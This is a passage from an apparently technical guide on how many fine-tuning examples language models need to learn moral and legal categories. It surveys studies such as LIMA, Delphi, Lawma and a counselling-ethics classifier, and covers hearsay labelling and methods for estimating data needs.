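Six examples can illustrate a label, but no developer would train a model on so few. Published figures for how many are enough range from about 60 to 1.7 million, mostly because researchers were teaching different things. A few dozen examples can teach a model what form its answers should take. One or two thousand can bring its labels close to those in a particular dataset, provided the new cases resemble the training examples. When the new texts are of a different kind, even 30,000 examples may work no better than a good prompt.

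### Form and tone

The lowest figure comes from Solaiman and Dennison. Before commissioning the 80 pairs for PALMS, they wrote some questions and answers themselves and fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 on a growing number of them. They tracked the model's punctuation, whether it answered the question, and whether its answers were about as long as the training answers. These measures mostly levelled off at around 60 examples. They therefore planned for 70 to leave a margin, and the ten questions on weak topics brought the total to 80.

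None of these measures depends on an answer's moral content. A model could do well on all of them while recommending a diet as a cure for cancer. Solaiman and Dennison published ratings of content for only one dataset size, 80 pairs, so we can't tell from their results whether 40 pairs would have worked as well or 800 would have worked better. They also suggested that larger models should need fewer examples, because the same 80 pairs improved the largest models most. That is a reasonable guess, but they didn't vary the number of pairs in that comparison.

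In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on only 1,000 prompts and answers. Three quarters of these came from online forums and how-to articles, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. Crowdworkers then compared the model's answers to 300 prompts with GPT-4's answers from April 2023, and rated them as good or better in 43% of cases. The researchers took this as support for their "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in its original training, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use.

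Zhou and colleagues also trained a smaller LLaMA on different datasets and had ChatGPT grade its answers for helpfulness on a six-point scale. Increasing the data up to 16-fold did not improve the grade. Filtering the answers for quality raised it by half a point, and varied questions worked better than how-to questions alone. When they added 30 conversations to the original 1,000 examples, the share of excellent replies in longer conversations rose from 45.2% to 76.1%.

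LIMA used 1,000 examples, but they contained a lot of text. The answers average nearly 700 tokens, so the loss covered roughly 685,000 answer tokens. A thousand one-word labels would supply only one or two thousand. This makes it hard to compare a number of essays with a number of labels.

LIMA's training data included 13 examples that partly or fully refuse a harmful request. The model answered 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts safely, but only six of the ten with malicious intent. It refused to give a celebrity's address, but told a user who planned to drug a neighbour's dog how to sedate it. Zhou and colleagues didn't train a comparison model without the 13 examples, so it is unclear how much they contributed.

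Later work supports LIMA's claim about style but not its wider claim about abilities. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned several base models on 100 to 10,000 examples of tasks such as maths and multi-step questions. Formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the data grew. They also trained two copies of the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 1,000 examples each. The copy trained on LIMA's data solved 14.7% of a set of school maths problems, and the copy trained on maths examples solved 46.5%.

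GPT-4o, acting as judge, nevertheless preferred the LIMA model's maths answers 84.4% of the time. A judge comparing answers may reward a pleasant style even when the result is wrong, which could also explain part of the plateau in LIMA's own experiments. Moral examples, like the maths problems, have recorded answers, so a developer should count how many labels the model gets right rather than rely on asking people or another model which response they prefer.

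### Familiar kinds of case

Jiang and colleagues measured how Delphi's accuracy on unseen cases from Norm Bank grew with the amount of training data. With 0.1% of the data, or at most 1,700 examples, accuracy was 86.9%. With all of it, accuracy was 93.2%. (The 92.8% given earlier comes from a separate test, in which people judged 1,000 of Delphi's answers.)

Going from 0.1% to 100% takes three tenfold increases, so each one added about 2.1 percentage points on average. Over the same range, the error rate fell from 13.1% to 6.8%. The average factor per tenfold increase is

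(6.8 / 13.1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.80

which means that each tenfold increase removed about a fifth of the remaining errors. If that rate continued, halving the errors again would take another thousandfold increase, to 1.7 billion examples. Whether the first halving was worthwhile depends on the use. For a social scientist sorting a million posts of the same kind, it would mean 63,000 fewer mistakes, but a pilot study might do just as well with the small set.

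Delphi probably didn't learn most of what it needed to reach 86.9% accuracy from its first 1,700 examples. When Jiang and colleagues put up to 30 examples in GPT-3's prompt, its accuracy on Norm Bank rose from 60.2% to 82.8% without any change to its weights. Thirty examples can hardly teach a model much about right and wrong, but they can show it which answers are allowed and how the annotators use phrases such as "it's okay" and "it's rude". Much of the early gain from fine-tuning may come from learning the same things.

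The choice of cases can matter more than their number. In the previous section's comparison, Delphi's mixed training set, which included actions in context, beat a set of bare actions seven times larger by 2.6 points. At 2.1 points per tenfold increase, the larger set should have led by about 1.8 points. Including context therefore added about 4.4 points, about the gain expected from a hundredfold increase in data. This estimate is rough because it assumes that both sets follow the same learning curve. The mixed set also had the advantage of resembling the test, which contained actions in context.

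Another way to define "enough" is the point at which a fine-tuned model matches a prompted one. Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, tested this on eight classification tasks, allowing for variation between training runs. Small fine-tuned models needed about 100 labelled texts on average to match large general ones. They needed significantly more when a task had only two labels, as is common in moral classification. *Fine-Tuned 'Small' LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models* (2024) put the point at about 200 examples for RoBERTa-large on four tasks. It compared RoBERTa-large with BART, which is older and much weaker than today's assistants, so the number would probably be higher now.

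### New kinds of text

The largest published test of training size on moral categories had less encouraging results. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini to recognise the five moral foundations, using sets of 50, 300, 3,000 and 30,000 texts. They held back a fifth of each set for validation, which left 40, 240, 2,400 and 24,000 texts for training. The texts came from a collection of 87,135 tweets, news sentences and Reddit comments that Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) assembled for *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer*.

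They then tested the models on four datasets of other kinds. Two contain short rules of thumb, one contains arguments of about 70 words, and one contains vignettes written by psychologists. For each of the five foundations on each dataset, they compared the model's AUC with that of the same model given only a prompt, making 20 comparisons in total.

| Texts | Passes through the data | Final training loss | Final validation loss | Result on new kinds of text |
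|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 0 | 0.066 | Often worse than prompting, especially for loyalty and sanctity |
| 300 | 3 | 0 | 0.089 | Often worse than prompting, especially for loyalty and sanctity |
| 3,000 | 3 | 0.023 | 0.036 | Better for care, authority and fairness, worse for loyalty and sanctity |
| 30,000 | 1 | 0.032 | 0.035 | Improved for most foundations, but prompting was still best in 12 of 20 comparisons |

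The small sets may have done harm because the model memorised them. Its training loss was zero while its validation loss was clearly higher, which is a sign of memorisation. The training settings may have made this worse. Chen and colleagues let OpenAI's fine-tuning service choose them, and for the two smallest sets it updated the weights after every text. Solaiman and Dennison, who also had a tiny dataset, used a learning rate 30 times lower than the default. Settings that changed the weights less might have reduced the harm to GPT-4o-mini, but Chen and colleagues didn't report testing this.

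Loyalty and sanctity are also the two rarest foundations in the collection, at 24% and 19% of texts. Among 40 training texts, only seven or eight would be positive examples of sanctity. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, since authority is only slightly more common than loyalty, at 27%, and improved with 3,000 texts. Still, a large sample can contain few examples of a rare category. If a category occurs in 1% of ordinary texts, a random sample of 5,000 contains only about 50 positive examples, and a developer would do better to search for more or write them.

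The validation loss barely changed between 3,000 and 30,000 texts, even though performance on new kinds of text improved for most foundations. The validation texts came from the same three sources as the training texts, so the loss gave little indication of how the model would do on text from other sources. A developer who watched only this loss would have stopped at 3,000 and missed the improvement. More than 30,000 texts might have brought further gains, but only about 60,000 remained in the collection after Chen and colleagues removed those needed for testing.

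Nguyen and colleagues used nine tenths of the same collection to train Mformer, a set of five small classifiers based on RoBERTa. Mformer did better than the prompted GPT-4o-mini on tweets, news and Reddit comments from the same sources as its training data. The prompted model did better on the rules of thumb and the vignettes for all five foundations. Results on the arguments were closer, with Mformer slightly ahead on loyalty (0.85 to 0.83) and sanctity (0.83 to 0.82).

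A model trained on a dataset partly learns how its annotators and compilers applied the categories. Nguyen and colleagues counted a foundation as present in a tweet or comment if even one annotator had marked it. For the psychologists' vignettes, at least 60% of about 30 annotators had to agree. Adding more tweets labelled under the looser rule would teach the model that rule more thoroughly, but wouldn't bring it any closer to the stricter one. Someone with a budget for another 3,000 labels should probably spend it on new sources if the model must handle unfamiliar texts, and check that the labels follow the same guidelines.

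### A new catalogue for a model that knows an old one

Training on one set of moral labels can make another easier to learn. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Delphi on 100 examples from each of the five parts of ETHICS. They compared it with T5-11B, the general language model it is based on, and UNICORN, a version of T5-11B with extra training on commonsense questions. Delphi was 2.5% to 100.9% more accurate than these baselines.

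These percentages are relative, so an increase of 100% could mean going from 10% accuracy to 20% or from 40% to 80%. The starting scores could well be low, since parts of ETHICS are scored strictly. One of the five parts also wasn't entirely new to Delphi, because Norm Bank contains the short commonsense scenarios from ETHICS. The result shows that earlier moral training helps when labels are scarce, but not that 100 examples are enough for a reliable classifier.

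Delphi had a similar result on hate speech, a subject further from its training. After training on 100 examples from one of two hate speech datasets, it beat the best baseline by 4.05% on the first dataset and 5.81% on the second. It still led, by 8.51% and 1.31%, when the test examples came from a different source than the 100 training examples. This is some evidence that broad moral training carries over to new kinds of text, whereas the fine-tuning on tweets and news carried over only partly.

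Delphi had been trained on 1.7 million judgements before it was given those 100 examples. The figure of 100 is therefore a fair guide for someone adding a category to an existing moral classifier, but a poor one for someone starting from a base model, which may never have had to give a moral verdict in a fixed format.

### What a stronger starting model changes

Raghavendra and colleagues found that better base models stayed ahead of weaker ones at every dataset size. For the tasks they studied, performance followed a power law,

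*P* ∝ *D*^(1/*b*)

where *P* is accuracy, *D* is the number of examples and *b* is a constant fitted to each model and task. (The formula can hold only over a limited range, because accuracy can't exceed 100%.) Larger models often gained more from additional data as well. A stronger model may therefore need fewer examples to reach a fixed score, but keep improving long after a weaker one would have levelled off.

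Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measured the same thing in bits instead of examples. They define a task's complexity, for a given model and target score, as the length of the shortest program that uses the model to reach that score. Any training data, extra weights or prompt in the program counts towards its length. Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, so they looked for short programs that reached the score, each of which gives an upper limit on the task's complexity.

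On maths, translation and instruction following, programs as small as 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some tasks. That is about the size of a thousand uncompressed cases of 150 characters each, roughly the length of the promise cases in the previous section. Models with only their original training could also score well, but typically needed programs of megabytes to gigabytes to reach their best scores. After further training as assistants, the models reached the same performance with programs several orders of magnitude shorter.

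This helps to reconcile LIMA with its critics. A little information can get a model to a respectable score, while the last improvements may need far more, and the two sides were studying different stages of improvement. But none of the three tasks involved moral categories, so we can't convert the kilobyte figures into a number of labels for "breaking a promise".

A stronger starting model also makes the prompting baseline harder to beat. Today's assistants can already explain what a promise is and follow a page of written guidelines, so examples in which the narrator plainly breaks a promise are likely to add little. The useful examples are those where the developer's decision differs from the model's default, or where the guidelines leave room for judgement.

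Someone still has to supply such decisions, even to a more capable model. Such a model can't infer from general knowledge that "might" never creates a promise, as in the previous section's example, because another developer could reasonably have decided the opposite. It may well learn the rule from fewer cases, or from one sentence in a prompt.

### The published numbers side by side

The table includes some studies from earlier sections. Example counts are totals for each experiment unless the row gives a number per task.

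| Study | Year | Model | Examples | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 2020 | ALBERT-xxlarge | More than 130,000, including test cases | Five parts of ETHICS | 71.0% on the ordinary test |
| Solaiman and Dennison | 2021 | GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | About 60 | Punctuation, answering the question, answer length | Mostly levelled off |
| Solaiman and Dennison | 2021 | GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 80 | Answers that match stated positions | Mean rating rose from 2.88 to 3.92 out of 5 |
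| Zhou and colleagues | 2023 | LLaMA, 65 billion parameters | 1,000 | Style of a helpful assistant | Half of 50 sampled answers excellent, six failures |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 2023 | Five RoBERTa-base classifiers | About 78,000 | Moral foundations in tweets, news and Reddit comments | AUC 4–12% above earlier methods on the same sources |
| Raghavendra and colleagues | 2024 | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 1,000 | School maths | 46.5%, against 14.7% with LIMA's data |
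| Pecher and colleagues | 2024 | Small fine-tuned models | About 100 on average | Eight text classification tasks | Matched large general models |
| *Fine-Tuned 'Small' LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models* | 2024 | RoBERTa-large | More than 200 | Four text classification tasks | Overtook BART without fine-tuning |
| Jiang and colleagues | 2021–2024 | Delphi, 11 billion parameters | At most 1,700 | Everyday moral judgements | 86.9% |
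| Jiang and colleagues | 2021–2024 | Delphi, 11 billion parameters | 1.7 million | Everyday moral judgements | 93.2% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 2021–2024 | Delphi, after Norm Bank | 100 per task | Five parts of ETHICS | 2.5–100.9% above baselines, in relative terms |
| Chen and colleagues | 2025 | GPT-4o-mini | 50 to 30,000 | Moral foundations in new kinds of text | Prompting still best in 12 of 20 comparisons at 30,000 |
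| Ouyang and colleagues | 2025 | GPT-4o | 6,000 | Advice, with some wrong answers in the data | Most harmful answers gone once half the data was correct |

### Estimating the number in advance

A developer would like to know how many examples a task needs before paying to label them. Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, developed a method that estimates this number from only 32 labelled examples. They first fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an assistant model with eight billion parameters, on 30 tasks from fields such as law, medicine and finance, using between 50 and 5,000 examples. Performance usually levelled off before 2,500 to 5,000 examples, but some tasks improved sharply with the first 50, while others hardly improved until the number of examples reached a threshold. A task's score before fine-tuning didn't reliably predict which pattern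 it would follow.

Delphi's steady gains up to 1.7 million examples don't necessarily contradict this, because a gain of two points per tenfold increase in examples would look almost flat on a graph that ends at 5,000.

Je and Raffel summarise each learning curve by the area *A* beneath it. They scale performance so that 0 is the score before fine-tuning and 1 is human level, or the best score they observed if that was higher. The number of examples runs along a logarithmic scale up to 5,000. An area near 1 means that a few examples suffice, and an area near 0 means that the gains come late. They estimate the area for a new task as follows:

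1. Run the model on up to 2,500 unlabelled cases and find the 10% on which it is least confident.
2. Label 32 of these.
3. For each of the 32, compute the gradient, which gives the direction in which training on that case alone would move the weights.
4. Compare every pair of gradients by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated, and take the median *s*.
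5. Convert the median into an area. For Llama 3.1, the fitted line is *A* = 0.310 + 0.545*s*.
6. Draw the predicted curve *y* = *x*^*p*, with *p* = (1 − *A*)/*A*, and read off the number of examples for the desired performance.

If the gradients for different cases point in similar directions, training on one case also helps with the others, so the model should need fewer examples. The last formula holds because the area under *x*^*p* between 0 and 1 is 1/(*p* + 1).

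The average similarity across the 30 tasks was 0.21, which gives an area of 0.42 and a *p* of 1.36. On that curve, a model gets 70% of the possible improvement from about 700 examples and 90% from about 2,600. These example counts are uncertain because the method's average error in the area is 0.086, which is enough to move the 700 to anywhere between about 350 and 1,200.

Even a rough estimate of how many examples are needed can save money. To reach 90% of human level, a developer who labelled all 5,000 cases at once would waste 2,602 labels on average. Starting with 50 labels and adding more in steps would waste none but take five extra training runs. Starting with the number Je and Raffel predicted would waste 701 labels and take one extra run.

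The method is hard to use for moral categories for several reasons. The fitted line differs between model families, so someone has to measure full learning curves on other tasks before using it with a new model. The method also requires gradients, which companies that offer fine-tuning as a service don't normally provide. The predicted curve assumes that the model can reach its ceiling within 5,000 examples. On two large collections of exam questions, performance stayed below about 75% of human level even after 10,000 examples, and the predictions were less accurate. Finally, "human level" is hard to define for a category on which people disagree, and a prediction based on 32 cases from one source is no guide to new kinds of text.

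### Finding the number for one's own catalogue

The safest approach is to measure a learning curve on the actual catalogue, starting small. For the promise labels, it could go like this:

1. **Set aside the tests.** Reserve some cases from the same writers for an in-domain test, and collect others from a different source, such as posts on an advice forum, for a new-domain test. Keep both halves of a contrast pair on the same side of the split, so that the model doesn't train on near-copies of test cases.
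2. **Measure the prompting baseline.** Give the model the full guidelines and a few examples in its prompt, and score it on both tests. A weak prompt would make fine-tuning look better than it is.
3. **Draw subsets at equal ratios.** Sizes of 50, 150, 450, 1,350 and 4,050 work well, because gains tend to come with each multiplication of the data. Keep the proportions of the labels constant and record how many cases each rare label has.
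4. **Repeat each run.** Train at least three times at each size, with a different random draw where the data allow it. Small sets vary most, and a single lucky run at 150 can hide the benefit of going to 450.
5. **Choose settings by accuracy.** Use a separate validation set to pick the learning rate and the number of passes for each size. Loss alone can mislead. Zhou and colleagues saw the quality of LIMA's answers improve while its loss on unseen text got worse.
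6. **Project the next step.** Plot the error rate against the number of examples, both on logarithmic scales, and extend the line to the next size.

Tests need to be large enough to detect the gains from adding examples. Suppose that on 10% of the test cases, one version of a model is right and another is wrong. With 200 test cases, the margin of error on the difference between their scores is about 4.4 percentage points, and with 1,000 it is about 2. A test of 200 cases would therefore often miss a gain of 2.1 points, which is how much Delphi improved with ten times as much training data.

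The developer should also set a stopping rule before seeing the results, such as stopping when an improvement of one percentage point would take more than 1,000 new labels. Suppose the error rate is 20% with 450 examples and 16% with 1,350. If each tripling continues to remove a fifth of the errors, the rate will be 12.8% with 4,050. That step requires 2,700 new labels for a 3.2-point improvement, or about 840 per point, so the developer should take it. The next tripling would require 8,100 new labels for about 2.6 points, or more than 3,000 per point, so the developer should stop at 4,050 examples.

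The developer should apply the rule separately to the overall score, the new-domain test and each label. If in-domain errors keep falling while new-domain errors stay flat, the developer should label cases from other sources next. If only "excused breach" lags behind, the writers should produce more excuses, both good and bad, rather than more ordinary breaches. If the fine-tuned model still doesn't outperform the prompt on either test at 1,350 examples, and there is no sign that the gap is closing, the developer can keep the prompt and use the labelled cases to test it.

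## Teaching legal categories

A legislature or a court has usually already settled what counts as an instance of a legal category, whereas a developer who wants a model to recognise broken promises has to decide whether "might" creates a promise. A legal label often requires several elements to all be present, and the same facts can need a different label in another jurisdiction or after the law changes.

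### Hearsay, element by element

LegalBench's three-part test for hearsay is shorter than the actual rule, and annotators need the rule's full wording. Under Arizona's version, *Ariz. R. Evid. 801* (2024), a gesture is a statement if the person intended it as an assertion. A statement is "out of court" unless the speaker makes it while testifying at the current trial or hearing. Testimony from an earlier trial can therefore be hearsay, even though the witness gave it in a courtroom.

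*Explainable Rule Application via Structured Prompting* (2025) works through a LegalBench case in which Martin smiles and nods when a police officer asks whether he punched James. The table shows a shortened version of that case and two variations.

| Case | Is there a statement? | Is it from outside the current trial? | Does the party use it to prove what it asserts? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
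| To prove that Martin punched James, an officer testifies that Martin nodded at the scene when she asked if he had done it. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hearsay |
| To prove that Martin punched James, a lawyer asks Martin at the trial if he did it, and Martin nods from the witness stand. | Yes | No | Yes | Not hearsay |
| To prove that Martin was conscious after the fight, an officer testifies that he nodded when she asked if he had punched James. | Yes | Yes | No | Not hearsay |

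If Martin had limped away instead of nodding, he would not have made a statement, because he would not have meant the limp to communicate anything.

The last two cases in the table are both labelled "not hearsay", but for different reasons. If annotators record only that label, the training data don't show which element is missing. Recording an answer for each of the three elements takes three judgements per case instead of one, but it helps the developer find gaps. For example, if every "not hearsay" case in a training set fails on the third element, the set contains no examples of testimony from the witness stand.

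It is less clear whether a model does better when it decides each element separately. *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning* tested this on LegalBench's hearsay cases by prompting eleven models available in late 2025. The model judged the elements, and a program derived the label. The average F1 was 75.9%, compared with 73.2% for a prompt with five labelled examples and 76.4% for a prompt to reason step by step. The 2.8-point gain over the five-example prompt was not statistically significant, and results varied widely between models. OpenAI's o3 gained 17 points, while Claude 4.5 Haiku lost 16. When the model combined its own answers instead of leaving that to the program, F1 was 75.2%, so most of the errors came from judging the elements rather than combining them. These experiments involved no fine-tuning, so they don't settle whether element labels are worth collecting as training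 data.

The method also requires a category whose elements fully determine which cases belong to it. In the same study, it scored an F1 of only 0.145 on diagnosing respiratory infections, where identical symptoms can have different causes, against 0.979 for a prompt with labelled examples. Many moral categories, such as sanctity, also lack elements that fully determine them.

### The same facts in another court or another year

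LegalBench's labels follow its simplified test, which can differ from the law. If Martin were on trial in a federal court and the prosecution offered his nod as evidence, it would not be hearsay, because the federal rules exclude from hearsay a party's own statement when the opposing side offers it. A developer who needs labels that match the law courts apply has to include such exclusions, which vary by jurisdiction and change over time.

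Suppose a witness, Ray, testifies that a traffic light was green. The other side wants to prove it was red by showing that Ray told a neighbour so after the crash. Federal courts used to treat this remark as hearsay. AAJ's *Proposed Amendments to Federal Rule of Evidence 801(d)(1)(A)* (2024), an information sheet from an American trial lawyers' association, explained that a witness's earlier inconsistent statement was exempt only if the witness had made it under oath at a formal proceeding. An order of the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) removed that condition from 1 December 2026, so Ray's remark is now "not hearsay" as long as the lawyers can cross-examine him about it.

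The order also covers trials already under way, "insofar as just and practicable", so for some pending cases the correct label depends on a judge's decision. Training data from before December may contain labels that were correct when written but are wrong for new trials. Under LegalBench's simplified test, Ray's remark is hearsay both before and after the change, because the test leaves out the exclusions.

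State courts have their own rules. A committee of the Colorado Judicial Branch (2025) decided not to pursue changes because the new federal wording seemed to come closer to Colorado's existing rule. Pennsylvania's *Part 8 · Hearsay* uses a different classification. If Ray had said "red" under oath in a deposition, his statement would be "not hearsay" in a federal court, but in Pennsylvania it would be hearsay that falls under an exception. The jury could hear it in either court, but the training labels would conflict. His unrecorded remark to the neighbour doesn't qualify for that Pennsylvania exception, which requires an oath, a signed document or a verbatim recording.

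Each legal label should include the jurisdiction and date of the rule it is based on. Without them, correct but different labels for the same facts will look like an annotator's mistake, and nobody will know which labels to revise when the law changes.

### How much legal data there is

Legal datasets range from a handful of training cases to hundreds of thousands. *LawInstruct* (2024) lists sizes for collections from many countries, and *Large-Language Memorization During the Classification of United States Supreme Court Cases* (2025) describes a database of that court's decisions. The largest set in the table below is CaselawQA, from *Lawma* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Nanda and colleagues, 2025).

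| Dataset | Size | What the label records |
|---|---|---|
| CaselawQA | 718,971 examples in 260 tasks | Features of US Supreme Court and appeals court decisions |
| Swiss Federal Supreme Court | 91,075 | How important a case is, based on citations |
| Supreme Court Database | About 8,500 cases | One of 15 broad and 279 narrow subject categories |
| Unfair terms of service | 5,532 | Type of unfair contract term |
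| Thai Supreme Court | 2,883 | Relevant articles of the criminal code |
| Valid Wills | 1,512 | Whether the law supports a statement |
| LegalBench | 162 tasks, 563 cases each on average | Mostly American law, especially contracts |
| LegalBench, hearsay only | 5 training and 94 test cases | Hearsay or not |

Large legal datasets often reuse existing labels. The Swiss labels come from citations, and the CaselawQA labels come from databases that political scientists and legal scholars built for their own research. These datasets can also have far fewer separate texts than examples. CaselawQA has only 24,916 court cases, with about 29 examples per case on average. LegalBench is small by design because it is meant to test models that learn from a prompt, and because lawyers' time is expensive.

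### Lawma and the comparison with larger models

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned five models on all 260 CaselawQA tasks at once. In one task, the model classifies a Supreme Court opinion by whether it overruled one of the Court's own precedents. The prompt's definition of overruling includes "disapproved" but excludes distinguishing a precedent. Other tasks cover a case's subject or whether a ruling was politically liberal or conservative. The labels record what courts did, so high accuracy is no evidence that a model can judge whether someone's conduct is lawful.

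The largest of the five, Lawma 8B, has eight billion parameters and labelled 87% of the test examples correctly. The smallest, with 135 million parameters, scored 77%, close to the 78% scored by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the prompted models. Always choosing the most common answer gave 40%.

To find out how many examples this takes, they also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B separately on ten of the tasks, with 10, 50, 100, 250, 500 or 1,000 examples. They did each run five times with different random examples, for 300 models in total. A few hundred examples were enough to match or beat Claude on seven of the ten tasks, and accuracy kept improving with more. At two dozen cases an hour, one research assistant could label 250 in about ten hours. But the number of examples needed to match Claude is uncertain, because its score on each task was measured on only 100 cases, and at 75% accuracy that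 gives a margin of error of eight or nine points.

These results look much better than those for moral foundations, where 30,000 examples often failed to beat a prompt. A likely reason is that Lawma's test cases came from the same databases as its training cases. Training on appeals court tasks alone raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on Supreme Court tasks by up to 18.8 points, but the gain shrank to 11.3 points as training continued. The model trained only on appeals cases scored 51.6% on the Supreme Court tasks, compared with 82.4% for Lawma 8B, which was trained on cases from both courts.

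Lawma's lead over prompted models is also partly due to the age of the comparison. Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from early 2025, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues didn't tune the prompts. More recent comparisons are closer. In *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025), which has since added newer models, a fine-tuned Llama with three billion parameters beat Claude Opus 4.6 with five examples in its prompt by 3.7 and 3.3 points on two datasets, though neither involves legal categories.

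*Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) trained a small classifier on 158 labelled answers to decide whether a chatbot's answer amounted to legal advice. The classifier reached a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two labels) of 0.77. A prompted model agreed more closely with the human annotators, but the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant on a test of 91 answers. The classifier was handicapped because it could read only the first 512 tokens, which truncated more than half of the answers, and it received neither the user's question nor the guidelines for what counts as legal advice.

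A small fine-tuned model can still outperform a current assistant when there are several hundred labels or more and new cases resemble the old ones. With 150 labels, an assistant with good instructions is probably the better choice, though cost can favor the small model, which is much cheaper to run on a million documents. The small model's lead may not last. According to CMS's *Small but mighty* (2026), a law firm's comment on the AI market, new general models often quickly overtake those fine-tuned for a field such as law, while fine-tuning for an individual firm may stay useful longer. That seems plausible for labels too, because a better general model will cover more law but not one firm's private conventions.

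In CaseHOLD, another common benchmark, the model reads part of a court opinion that cites an earlier case and picks from five options the point of law that the earlier case established. Vaddi (2026), in *Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?*, tested nine small or inexpensive models on it by prompting alone. With three worked examples in the prompt, Alibaba's Qwen3-A3B scored 71.2% and GPT-4o-mini 67.9%, while random guessing would score 20%. On a harder task, predicting exactly which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights a state had violated, the best model averaged 6.3%. An answer to that task counts as correct only if the whole set of articles is right, and there are 2,048 possible sets.

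### A written professional code

Professional codes resemble law in that a recognised body writes them and members must follow them. In *First, Do No Harm*, Xu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained models to recognise breaches of the American Psychological Association's ethical principles in counselling sessions. Clinical experts defined 15 types of mistake that novice counsellors make, plus a category for good practice. One type is cultural insensitivity, as when a client from a culture that puts family first feels guilty about doing so, and the counsellor replies, "You need to put yourself first."

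Real sessions rarely come with labels for such mistakes, so Xu and colleagues generated labelled sessions. They instructed a language model to play a counsellor who keeps making one chosen mistake, and used that mistake as the label. Another simulated speaker played the client. They generated six sessions for each combination of 106 clients and 16 categories, or 10,176 in total, of which 9,915 remained after cleaning and expert review.

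They then trained models with supervised fine-tuning, followed by reinforcement learning. The second stage rewarded a model for identifying the mistake correctly and for explaining it in a way that helped a weaker model find it. The table gives the F1 score for naming the principle the counsellor had violated.

| Model | F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompt only | 45.7% |
| GPT-4o with retrieval | 73.1% |
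| Qwen3-14B, prompt only | 38.7% |
| Qwen3-14B with retrieval | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, supervised fine-tuning only | 70.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, both stages | 94.4% |

Qwen3-14B's final score of 94.4% is far above GPT-4o's, but with supervised fine-tuning alone the model was slightly behind GPT-4o with retrieval, where a program looks up related material and adds it to the prompt. Labelled examples therefore don't account for the whole result. They were still necessary, at least for the smaller Qwen3-8B, which scored 88.6% with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, 75.2% with supervised fine-tuning alone and 47.3% with reinforcement learning alone.

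Naming the right principle was also much easier than finding the offending sentences. Qwen3-14B identified exactly the right set of sentences in only 17.4% of sessions, compared with 14.1% for GPT-4o with retrieval. The simulated counsellor makes the same kind of mistake throughout a session, so a model might recognise the counsellor's general manner without working out which remark did the harm. Real novices are unlikely to be so consistent, so the 94.4% may not carry over to their sessions.

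### From naming a violation to not committing it

A model that correctly labels an act as unlawful may still help a user carry it out. Suppose the training data contain the case "A large restaurant chain advertises for waiters and states that nobody over 45 may apply", with the question "Is this lawful under US federal law?" and the label "unlawful". Training on this case makes the model more likely to answer that question with "unlawful", but the loss does not measure what the model writes when a manager asks it to draft the advertisement.

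Many legal categories give a model no reason to refuse a request. A person does nothing wrong by telling a neighbour that a light was red, even if a court would later treat the remark as hearsay. A lawyer may also need help with a document about an unlawful act, such as a complaint against a restaurant chain. So the developer has to decide separately which labels should affect the model's conduct, and how.

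To test part of the step from recognising violations to behaving well, Xu and colleagues gave feedback from their trained version of Qwen3-8B to another model playing a novice counsellor, and measured how well the novice then counselled. Its score for the working relationship with the client rose from 4.68 to 6.06 with this feedback, and to 5.05 with feedback from the untrained Qwen3-8B. It also improved on five other measures of counselling quality. This is evidence that recognising violations can improve conduct when the diagnosis is turned into advice.

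But the model that improved was not the one that had learned the labels, and the six measures cover general counselling quality, not the number of ethical violations. The experiment does not show whether the trained model would avoid the same mistakes if it did the counselling itself. Six psychology students felt more confident after reading the model's feedback on their own practice sessions, but this does not show what they would do with a client.

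To test whether a model refuses to carry out acts it labels unlawful, a developer can write two prompts for each act. One describes the act and asks for the label, and the other requests the act. The main measure is the share of acts that the model labels unlawful but still carries out. The test should also include lawful requests that resemble the unlawful ones, such as a request for a job advertisement that requires delivery drivers to hold a driving licence. Otherwise a model that refuses everything to do with hiring would get a perfect score.

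### Supplying the rule or training on examples

Because legal rules are written down, a developer can put a rule's text in the prompt instead of training the model. LegalBench does this in its rule-application tasks. In one, the model reads in the prompt that the Uniform Commercial Code governs sales of movable goods, while the common law governs contracts for land and services. It then decides which applies when Alice sells Bob her bike for $50. Other tasks involve sections of the tax code, or when a federal court can hear a dispute between citizens of different states.

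A rule written in a prompt is much easier to update than one learned through training. When the hearsay rule changed on 1 December, developers who relied on a prompt had to replace one paragraph, while those who relied on training had to find the affected cases, relabel them and train again. The prompt can also include Pennsylvania's rule for one user and the federal rule for another, and a lawyer can read it to check which rule the model has been given.

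But the people who apply a rule often know things it leaves out. Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trace2Policy*, studied this at a Chinese logistics company, where auditors decide appeals over who is liable for damaged parcels. The company's rules aren't law, but the problem is similar. A language model wrote a first set of rules from records of the auditors' decisions. Five models averaged 69.2% accuracy with these rules, no better than the 70.3% they averaged without any. The rules missed unwritten conventions, such as starting a comment with "C:" to show that the reviewer was reassigning liability and so accepting the appeal.

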